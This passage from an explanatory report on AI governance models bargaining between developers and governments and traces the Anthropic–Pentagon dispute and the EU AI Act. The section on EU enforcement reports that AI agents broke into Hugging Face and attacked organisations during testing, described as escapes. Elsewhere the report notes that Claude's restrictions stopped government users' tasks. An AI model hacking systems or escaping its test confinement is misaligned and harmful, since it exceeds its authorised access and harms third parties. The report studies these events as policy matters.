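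A rival developer that imposes no limits would help the ministry get a lower price. If the rival raises the ministry's fallback from 40 to 60, the formula gives the ministry 65 and the developer 35, so the ministry pays 10 less and the limits stay. If the ministry could also punish the developer and cut the developer's fallback from 30 to 0, the split would be 80–20. Even then, both would do better by keeping the limits and changing the price. If there is no punishment and the ministry's fallback rises above 70, the two should not do business.

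Two changes to the example would remove the limits. One is that the ministry may be thinking about its other contracts. If keeping the limits would encourage five other suppliers to demand their own, each costing the ministry 8, removing them is worth 60 to the ministry. It should then pay the developer between 50 and 60 to give them up.

The ministry might also refuse to trade limits for money. If it insists on removing them at the original price, the developer gets 45 − 50 = −5 by accepting and 30 by walking away. The developer therefore gives in only if it expects to lose more than 35 as punishment for refusing. If it thinks there is an even chance that a court will cancel the punishment before it does any harm, the threatened loss has to be more than 70.

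### From the 2025 contracts to the ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 they began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. The $200 million agreement followed in July. In August, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to offer the model to all three branches.

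Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for classified work with those bans in place.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. For three months from December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft clauses. Hegseth's January memorandum, which required the "all lawful uses" clause in every AI contract, left Michael less room to compromise.

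Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other vendors and none would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. On February 26 Amodei announced that the company could not "in good conscience" accept.

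At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

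Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letter that day. It sued in two courts on March 9.

### The reasons each side gave

The government's main argument was about who should be in charge. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* summarises the brief the institute filed for the government. The brief argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm.

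Michael gave more specific reasons. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at the December 4 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander could hardly wait for a company's answer during an attack. He objected that an Anthropic executive, talking with a Pentagon software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He also warned that Anthropic could build its own judgments into an AI model whose workings the military could not inspect.

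Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, so requiring use to be "lawful" offered less protection than it appeared to. Anthropic also said that giving up these limits would defeat its founders' purpose in starting the company.

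Anthropic denied wanting a say in military operations. Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to any particular operation, and he told the Pentagon that this included the one Michael had complained about. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

Anthropic had a good argument for the clause, because a law can lag years behind a technology, but so did the Pentagon against it, because an elected government has good reason not to let its suppliers fill the gap. Neither argument explains why the Pentagon needed to do more than change suppliers. To justify going further, it had to argue that Anthropic would be dangerous even as a supplier to the Pentagon's contractors.

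### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon seem to contain similar bans. In July the company said that they prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI to many of the same limits it had punished another developer for demanding.

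Residual control offers a way to reconcile the two. A ban can let either the government or the supplier decide what counts as directing a weapon. OpenAI described its role as helping to "inform those decisions, not make them alone", which sounds more like leaving the decision to the government. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Both had reasons to describe the deal as they did, and OpenAI's summary does not show who makes the final decision.

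### Two courts and two laws

On March 26 Judge Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military purchasing during a war.

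Judge Lin's final ruling, on August 27, went heavily against the government. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic was not an adversary, and that the law gave Hegseth no power to order contractors to boycott the company. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a "backdoor" into the models it had supplied.

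She also concluded that the government had acted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and that this violated the First Amendment. In his memorandum, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She thought the friendly email he sent a day after the designation was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the government, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. Claude's restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more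 than once. According to Judge Lin's ruling, though, one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was a problem with the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix it.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the court also accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over checking its systems one at a time. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the act concerned hostile or deceptive interference, and warned that the government could now designate any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction the government disliked. Under the majority's reasoning, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might also qualify for designation.

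Both rulings could be correct, because the two designations rest on different laws. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that it had excluded a supplier for refusing an essential contract term. The appeals court pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal through years of Anthropic's public advocacy.

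### The position in December 2026

Anthropic needed to win both cases but won only one. The government-wide order and the boycott remain blocked, but the second designation is still in force, so defence contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*).

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

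Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two that Judge Lin said were still in dispute in February. Michael may have meant Anthropic's ordinary terms, which would matter to weapons makers that buy Claude themselves.

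### How the outcome compares with the model

The bargaining model fits Anthropic's conduct fairly well. The company gave up the restrictions that mattered less to it, kept the two that mattered most, and was willing to lose the contract. The model fits the Pentagon's conduct less well. Under the model, the Pentagon would have accepted Amodei's offer of an orderly departure if it had a good enough alternative, and otherwise would have kept the limits and asked for a better price. Judge Lin's account of the talks mentions draft clauses and a deadline, but no offer to trade the limits for money.

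Private information explains the failure of the talks poorly. The two sides had exchanged detailed positions for three months and knew what they disagreed about. They may still have misjudged how the courts would rule, though neither was entirely wrong, since each won once in court.

The government later argued to Judge Lin that it could not trust any promise from Anthropic, because the company could secretly alter a future model to suit its own moral judgments, whatever a contract said. She inferred that accepting the clause on February 27 would not have saved Anthropic. Such distrust would be a commitment problem of the kind that makes a deal impossible. But the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract after the designation, and buyers test each new version before using it, so the argument looks more like a later justification than the cause of the break.

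Indivisibility does not explain the dispute either, since Michael thought the drafts were nearly acceptable. The remaining explanation, the effect on other negotiations, accounts for most of what happened. Hegseth had committed himself in January to one clause for every AI supplier, and he and Trump announced the punishment on social media before anyone had prepared the legal case for it. This explanation fits either court's account of the motive, because a buyer might make an example of a supplier to protect a contract term or to discourage criticism, and an observer would see much the same thing in both cases.

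OpenAI's contract complicates this explanation. If the Pentagon wanted to show that it would accept no limits, it undermined that message by agreeing to some in the contract. It may have been protecting a narrower precedent, that a supplier must not refuse in public or keep the final decision for itself.

### Effects on sales and hiring

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50–100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the Pentagon agreement's maximum annual value. Almost all of the government's power over the company therefore came from its influence over other customers. Anthropic had a legal incentive to estimate high, because it needed to prove serious harm.

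Some of the harm to Anthropic was real. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. A partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration. But Judge Lin's injunction suspended the broadest measures within a month, so no one can observe their effect over a full year.

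Investors still valued the company highly after the exclusion. Its valuation was $380 billion in February, according to Grogan, and the appeals court noted reports of more than $900 billion by September. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported that the company raised $81.3 billion on November 19 in the largest stock-market listing ever. The shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. They were at about $88 the next morning, when Michael gave his interview, but they had already been falling since they opened.

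This rise doesn't show that defying the Pentagon helped Anthropic, because its models improved enormously over the same months and investors were putting money into the whole industry. It would be better to compare Anthropic's sales to companies that do no government work with a rival's sales to such companies. If Anthropic's sales rose relative to the rival's after February, customers may have been rewarding its stand. The harm could be measured by any fall in its sales to contractors.

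Hiring is even harder to judge. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, which suggests that its position was popular with people it would like to recruit. But supporting a rival in court is much easier than joining it, so the number of researchers who moved between the companies before and after February would be better evidence.

### How much rivals weakened Anthropic

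In February, Anthropic's Claude was the only model running on the Pentagon's secret networks, so the "many other vendors" Hegseth mentioned could not yet replace it there. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. By setting a six-month phase-out, the Pentagon implicitly acknowledged that it could not switch at once.

By September 10, the Pentagon had nonetheless moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). The rest was due to follow within weeks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Being the only approved supplier had protected Anthropic for about half a year. Its rivals' willingness to step in made the Pentagon's threat to leave credible, even before their models were ready.

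The government treated Anthropic very differently where the company had no close rival. After Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model was skilled at hacking, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using the model. Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

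Anthropic has since made a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to approved American public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that organisations in an earlier trial had, by their own count, found at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. At one of them, the defence contractor Booz Allen, a single analyst reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken larger teams months.

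This contrast supports the prediction that a developer gets better terms where the government can't replace it, but other differences could also explain it. The security teams that wanted Mythos were mostly not the officials who had fallen out with Amodei, and finding software flaws doesn't involve either of the banned uses.

### Purchasing rules and willing suppliers

The Pentagon now requires its AI contracts to include the clause that started the dispute. Language models bought by civilian agencies already had to meet the December 2025 principles on truth-seeking and neutrality. Both rules specify what a developer's model must do or allow, in addition to the usual conditions on price and security.

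A standard clause in federal contracts extends the ban on Claude to contractors, who may not supply or use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". Many have been asked to certify that they don't. The wording is vague enough that a contractor may not know whether the ban covers an accounting tool built on Claude, or a program that its military and civilian staff share. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products altogether to be safe, which would bring back part of the boycott that Judge Lin blocked.

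The appeals court's decision also changes the next negotiation, because a developer that refuses a term now knows that the Pentagon can lawfully designate it unless the full court or Congress intervenes. In the formula, this worsens every supplier's fallback, including those that have never argued with the government. The Pentagon will probably get better terms from its current suppliers, but some companies may decide not to become suppliers.

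Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed managers at AI companies about contracting with the Defense Department, then interviewed some of them. The managers generally found the department an attractive customer, despite its contracting rules. They preferred contracts that the department awards quickly and that both sides negotiate and can adjust as the work proceeds. Fixed requirements and rules not found in commercial business put them off.

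Bowne recommends that the department make more use of "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the normal purchasing rules. A uniform "any lawful use" clause works against that flexibility because it removes one of the most sensitive terms from negotiation. Bowne finished the study in February 2023, before the leading developers had large military contracts, and it covered AI companies of every size. A small company that sells image-recognition software to the air force may care much more about fast payment than about who controls unforeseen uses. Leading developers have many other customers, so the clause is more likely to deter them.

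## Rules, compliance and withdrawal from a market

A law applies to every company in a market, whereas purchasing terms bind only the companies that want a government's business. A company can still break the law or stop selling in that market. *AI regulation* (2025), a journal article by Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, describes AI regulation as a game that governments and companies play in turns, and extends the game to governments that compete with each other.

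### A game played in turns

The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, the company complies or evades. If the company evades, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and the company then decides whether to stay in the market. The game is easiest to solve backwards from the last decision, since each side has to anticipate the other's next move.

Suppose the market is worth 100 to the company and complying with the rule costs 30. If the company broke the rule and the government enforced it, fines and forced changes would cost the company 50. The company would still stay, because it would have 50 left, whereas it would get nothing if it withdrew. The government can therefore enforce the rule without driving the company away. If the protection the rule gives the public is worth 25 and enforcement costs 10 in staff and lawyers, the government would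 enforce. The company foresees this and complies, because that leaves it with 70 instead of 50.

Now suppose the company's home country would respond to enforcement with tariffs, which raises the cost of enforcement to 40. The government would then rather tolerate evasion, so the company evades and keeps the full 100. A government that foresees this may not pass the rule.

A company usually can't be sure what the government will do, so it compares the cost of complying with the expected penalty, which is the cost of being caught multiplied by the chance of being caught. If complying costs 30 and being caught costs 50, the company complies when the chance of being caught is at least 60%. Companies with different compliance costs may respond differently to the same expected penalty. If the expected penalty is 30, a company that can comply for 20 will do so, while a rival that would have to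 spend 45 will evade.

The company leaves only if compliance and the expected penalty would each cost more than 100. If compliance cost 120 but the expected penalty was only 40, it would stay and break the rule. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

A threat to leave a market can protect a company that is breaking the rules. If the company really would leave, enforcing the rule would prevent a harm of 25 but deprive the public of a product worth 60. But leaving would also end the company's profits from that market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if the bloc's planned AI rules proved too onerous. OpenAI stayed, and later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

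### Who moves first

Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, study how the order of moves changes the result. They use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader acts first, knowing that a follower will see the move and make its best reply. The company chooses a strategy π, which determines its AI's scores μ(π) on six measures, including security and fairness. The regulator chooses rules ω, which cost the company c(μ, ω). The company wants to maximise its return J, and the regulator wants to minimise a loss L that reflects the risks of AI.

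- If the company leads, it chooses π to maximise J(μ(π), c(μ, ω\*(π))), where ω\*(π) is the regulator's best reply to π.
- If the regulator leads, it chooses ω to minimise L(μ(π\*(ω)), ω), where π\*(ω) is the company's best reply to ω.

Zhang and colleagues do not put numbers into these formulas, but a small example shows why the order matters. In each cell, the company's payoff comes first and the regulator's second.

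| | Strict rules | Light rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 6, 6 | 7, 8 |
| Bold model | 2, 1 | 10, 3 |

If the company goes first, it releases the bold model. Strict rules would then take a popular product away from its users, so the regulator settles for light rules, and the company gets 10 while the regulator gets 3. If the regulator goes first, it sets strict rules, the company builds the cautious model, and each gets 6.

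As with approval standards in licensing, going first helps the regulator only if it keeps to its rules. If the company expects the regulator to relent in order to get a payoff of 8 instead of 6, it will build the bold model, and the regulator will get 3.

Zhang and colleagues would let companies lead in ordinary civilian uses, where officials can't foresee much and mistakes, such as a poor shopping recommendation, do little harm. They want the regulator to lead in military and safety-critical uses, and for any system above a certain level of capability. Events cannot refute this, because it is advice about who should lead. They also leave J and L unspecified, so their framework can't be used to predict how strict the rules will be. It does reflect a real difference between Europe, which wrote its rules for advanced models before enforcing them, and the United States, whose order of June 2026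 came three days after Anthropic had released its models.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A hospital's AI assistant may come from a small firm that has adapted a developer's general-purpose model. A regulator can set safety standards for the developer, the small firm or both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a low standard for the small firm alone can make the product less safe than no standard.

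In the simplest version of their model, the creator brings the technology to a safety level β₀, and the adapter then raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more. The creator gets a share δ of the revenue, and each side's costs rise with the square of its own effort:

- Creator's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Adapter's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, while c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety work is for each firm. If all three equal 1 and the two firms share revenue equally, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation, because any further work would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is then 0.50.

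Now suppose the regulator requires adapters to reach 0.49, slightly less than they already achieve. If the creator does nothing, the adapter will have to provide all the required safety to sell the product legally. The creator therefore stops investing in safety, and its profit rises from 0.188 to 0.245. Safety falls to 0.49, all of it added by the adapter, which makes almost no profit but still prefers that to abandoning the product.

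| Rule | Creator's effort | Adapter's effort | Final safety | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Creator must reach 0.50, adapter 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The drop in safety can be much larger. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.50 makes it profitable for the creator to stop investing in safety, so a standard just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. A lower standard changes nothing, and one above 0.50 raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak standard reduces safety. The firms may renegotiate their shares once they know the rule. In the paper's solution for a standard of 0.49,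 the creator then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half the safety work, but the product's safety still reaches only 0.49.

Regulating both firms can leave both better off. If the creator must reach 0.50 and the adapter 1.00, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.250. An informal promise wouldn't achieve this, because once the creator had reached 0.50, the adapter would earn 0.313 by adding only 0.25, leaving the creator with 0.125. A law prevents this, which gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

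The table also suggests that a developer would prefer rules that apply to both firms. The developer earns most under such rules, slightly less when only the adapter is regulated, and least when it is the only firm regulated.

The result depends on the adapter being able to do the creator's safety work. A small firm can filter a medical assistant's answers, but it can't remove a frontier model's ability to write malicious code. If the creator neglected such a danger, there might be no adapter that could meet the standard, and the creator would then lose its own sales. Backfiring is therefore a more realistic worry for faults that either firm could fix than for catastrophic risks. The bargaining model also assumes that customers pay for safety and that nobody breaks the rules.

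### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Separate rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions. These systems often run on another company's model.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, when the main high-risk rules were also due to apply. On July 27, 2026, an amending law called the AI Omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk rules until December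 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, and eased the requirements for some categories of business. It also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The law firm Cooley traces the delay to missing technical standards and to pressure from industry and member states. Without the standards, companies did not know exactly how to comply. Data Protection Report (2026) found that most member states were also not on track to name their enforcement authorities by August. In the game's terms, compliance would have been expensive and the expected penalty low, so many companies would probably have evaded the rules. The delay therefore removed less protection than the dates suggest. But it put companies that had prepared early at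 a disadvantage, and it gives others a reason to doubt that the new dates will hold.

For 16 months, Europe can enforce its rules on model creators while most duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. This is the reverse of the combination that backfires. In the example, regulating only the creator raised safety from 0.50 to 0.75, but regulating both raised it to 1.00.

A developer can also change its product so that fewer rules apply. The Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that pays a penalty if its model is less open than a threshold. Suppose a model would earn 50 if closed and bring benefits worth 35 if open. A penalty of 10 would not change the developer's choice, but a penalty of 20 would lead it to open the model. A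 better model that earns 100 when closed would stay closed in either case. The exemption is therefore more likely to attract developers of weaker models than developers of leading ones.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales. If a developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine equals 15% of a year's European sales. If serving those customers costs it little, that is about 15 on the game's scale, where the market is worth 100. A certain fine of 15 would not justify spending 30 on compliance. But the Commission can also order a model off the market, which would cost the developer 100. Adding a 15% chance of removal to the certain fine would raise the expected penalty to 30, enough to match the cost of compliance. Large developers may therefore worry more about removal than about fines.

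*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff. That may be enough to oversee the few developers with the most advanced models, though it would be far too few to check every AI product in Europe. It helps that the Commission can demand information rather than find everything itself.

The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these developers, sent its first formal questions in late August. Some concerned security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who represents such companies, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

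The first serious test concerns events in July. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic said that Claude models had attacked three organisations during its own testing. Both companies told the Commission before the public knew, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But in November the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she had just sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

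The Commission now has to decide whether to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to do so in December or possibly January, but officially it has only asked for information. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers models on the market and not those still in testing. A Commission official replied in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules apply once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. A court may have to settle the question.

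Enforcement could also provoke the US government. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump warned that it would pay "a very big price". In the game, a threat of this kind raised the government's loss from enforcement from 10 to 40. Punishing one company to gain 25 in protection is then not worthwhile. If the punishment also persuaded four other developers to take more care, each adding 5 in protection, the total gain would be 45 and the government should go ahead. Campaigners use similar reasoning. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

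Formal proceedings would show that the Commission is willing to bear some of this cost. If it instead drops the matter without getting answers to its questions, developers will have reason to lower their estimates of the expected penalty.

### Products withheld from Europe

Companies rarely leave a whole market over one rule, but they often hold back a product or feature. If a feature would earn 10 in Europe, but complying with the rule would cost 15 and breaking it would bring an expected penalty of 15, the company would lose money by launching it either way. It can withhold the feature and keep its other European sales, worth 100.

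The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, compared the release of 375 language models in the United States, the EU and Britain between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, according to tportal's *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om*. Regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Meta delayed or withheld the highest share of its releases, 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached EU users of its web app 71 days late.

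The difference between the EU and Britain is useful because their data protection laws, which were the biggest regulatory obstacle, are similar. The researchers attribute the EU's higher figure to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. That fits the game, since a higher expected penalty under similar written rules should keep more products out. The EU is also a much larger market, which alone should have made companies more willing to launch there. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of enforcement, because the EU has other digital laws that Britain lacks.

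These figures reveal little about the AI Act, since the study ended before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, is the most prominent recent case. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reported that Apple launched it in September 2026, including in Britain, but not in China or on iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. Apple's dispute with the European Commission concerns the Digital Markets Act, which requires Apple to let competing services work with its devices. Apple objected that this would give other AI tools "unprecedented access" to users' data. According to Commission statements in OSnews' *Once again, Apple blatantly lies about the EU’s DMA*, Apple asked for an exemption of at least 18 months, and the Commission refused.

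Apple loses little by holding out because it still sells iPhones in Europe. The Commission also has a reason to hold out, since exempting Apple would invite requests from every other large platform. Each side probably expects European customers to blame the other. If few customers care about the assistant, neither side will face much pressure to give way.

A model may reach Europe late for reasons other than a company avoiding European law. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) dates the EU's access to Mythos 5 to September, three months after Anthropic released the model. The American export order in June had barred all foreigners from it, so the US government may have caused part of the delay.

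### Several governments at once

A company that sells in many countries must also decide how many versions of its product to make. Suppose Europe's rule costs 30 to meet, which leaves the European market worth 70. Keeping a separate European version would cost a further 20, while selling the European version everywhere would lose 10 from customers elsewhere who preferred the original. The company would choose the single version, and Europe would have set the standard for the world. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them.

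If selling the European version elsewhere would cost 50, the company would make two versions. In this outcome, called multiple local regimes, governments tolerate some evasion and companies still operate across borders. If selling the European version everywhere and making two versions would each cost more than 70, the company would leave Europe.

The other two outcomes depend on how governments respond to the cost of these differences. If five countries each required a separate version costing 20, a common rule that needed only one version would save 80. Governments might then harmonise their rules, as competition authorities have partly done for mergers, though each would have to give up some of its preferences. In the outcome Lancieri and colleagues call global fragmentation, governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and companies must build separate products or abandon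 some markets.

A developer can easily turn off a feature in one country, but it usually tests a model's safety once, before selling it anywhere. Rules on safety testing are therefore more likely to spread abroad than rules on how a product handles personal data. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But the American signatories already tested their models, so their signatures alone don't show that Europe changed what they do elsewhere.

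### American states and federal override

American states can set standards for each other in the same way. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A plan written for California in effect covers Texas too, because the developer sells the same model in both states.

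The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of that size. The simple game therefore predicts that companies will comply only if doing so also costs them little. It probably does, since the leading developers were publishing safety plans before the law required them. To enforce a costlier requirement, such as a six-month delay before release, a state would need a much larger penalty.

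A developer would rather follow one rule than many. Suppose five states have different rules that cost it 10 each, or 50 in total, while a single federal rule would cost 25. The developer would most like a federal ban on state rules with nothing to replace them. But if Congress had only a 10% chance of passing that ban, holding out for it would cost the developer 45 on average, so it should accept the federal rule.

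In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

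After those failures, a company seeking an override had more reason to offer some federal regulation in return. Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 included both. But this is only one example, and Anthropic had supported some regulation before the ban failed.

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws reasonably complain about cost, since even a well-designed state law can become a burden if 49 others differ from it. They also object that California's voters in effect decide for the whole country. The case for an override is weaker when a safety law applies only to the richest developers, who can afford the paperwork. An override would also end state experiments from which Congress might learn which rules work. Its effect on safety depends mainly on what federal rule, if any, replaces the state laws.

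### The 2025 forecast

In 2025 Lancieri and colleagues predicted "strategic fragmentation". A common global regime or a Brussels effect for AI was, in their view, unlikely in the short to medium term. They expected governments to insist on independence where it mattered most to them, such as in computing infrastructure or training data, and to cooperate selectively with allies. They thought the greatest danger was that companies would persuade governments everywhere to harmonise around very little regulation.

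By late 2026 the world still had no global AI regime. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU renewed its push for an international agreement in November, hoping that the American midterm elections had weakened Trump's resistance. Governments have also asserted control over what they consider strategic, as with the American order against Anthropic and China's limits on its AI companies.

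Later events fit their account of the United States less well. They took Trump's executive order of January 2025, which rescinded several of Biden's safety measures, as a sign that the country was trying to attract AI companies with light regulation. Eighteen months later, the US government made Anthropic shut down two models within hours, while the EU was still waiting for its enforcement powers, so a developer looking for predictable rules might have preferred Europe that summer.

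The world is also much less fragmented than in the forecast's most extreme outcome, in which each country becomes an AI island. Companies delayed or withheld at least 11% of releases in the EU, so up to 89% arrived there without a notable delay. The forecast is so vague that almost any outcome short of a treaty would fit it. A more precise version would predict how the share of withheld models changes now that the Commission can enforce the AI Act.

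### Whether rivalry makes every country deregulate

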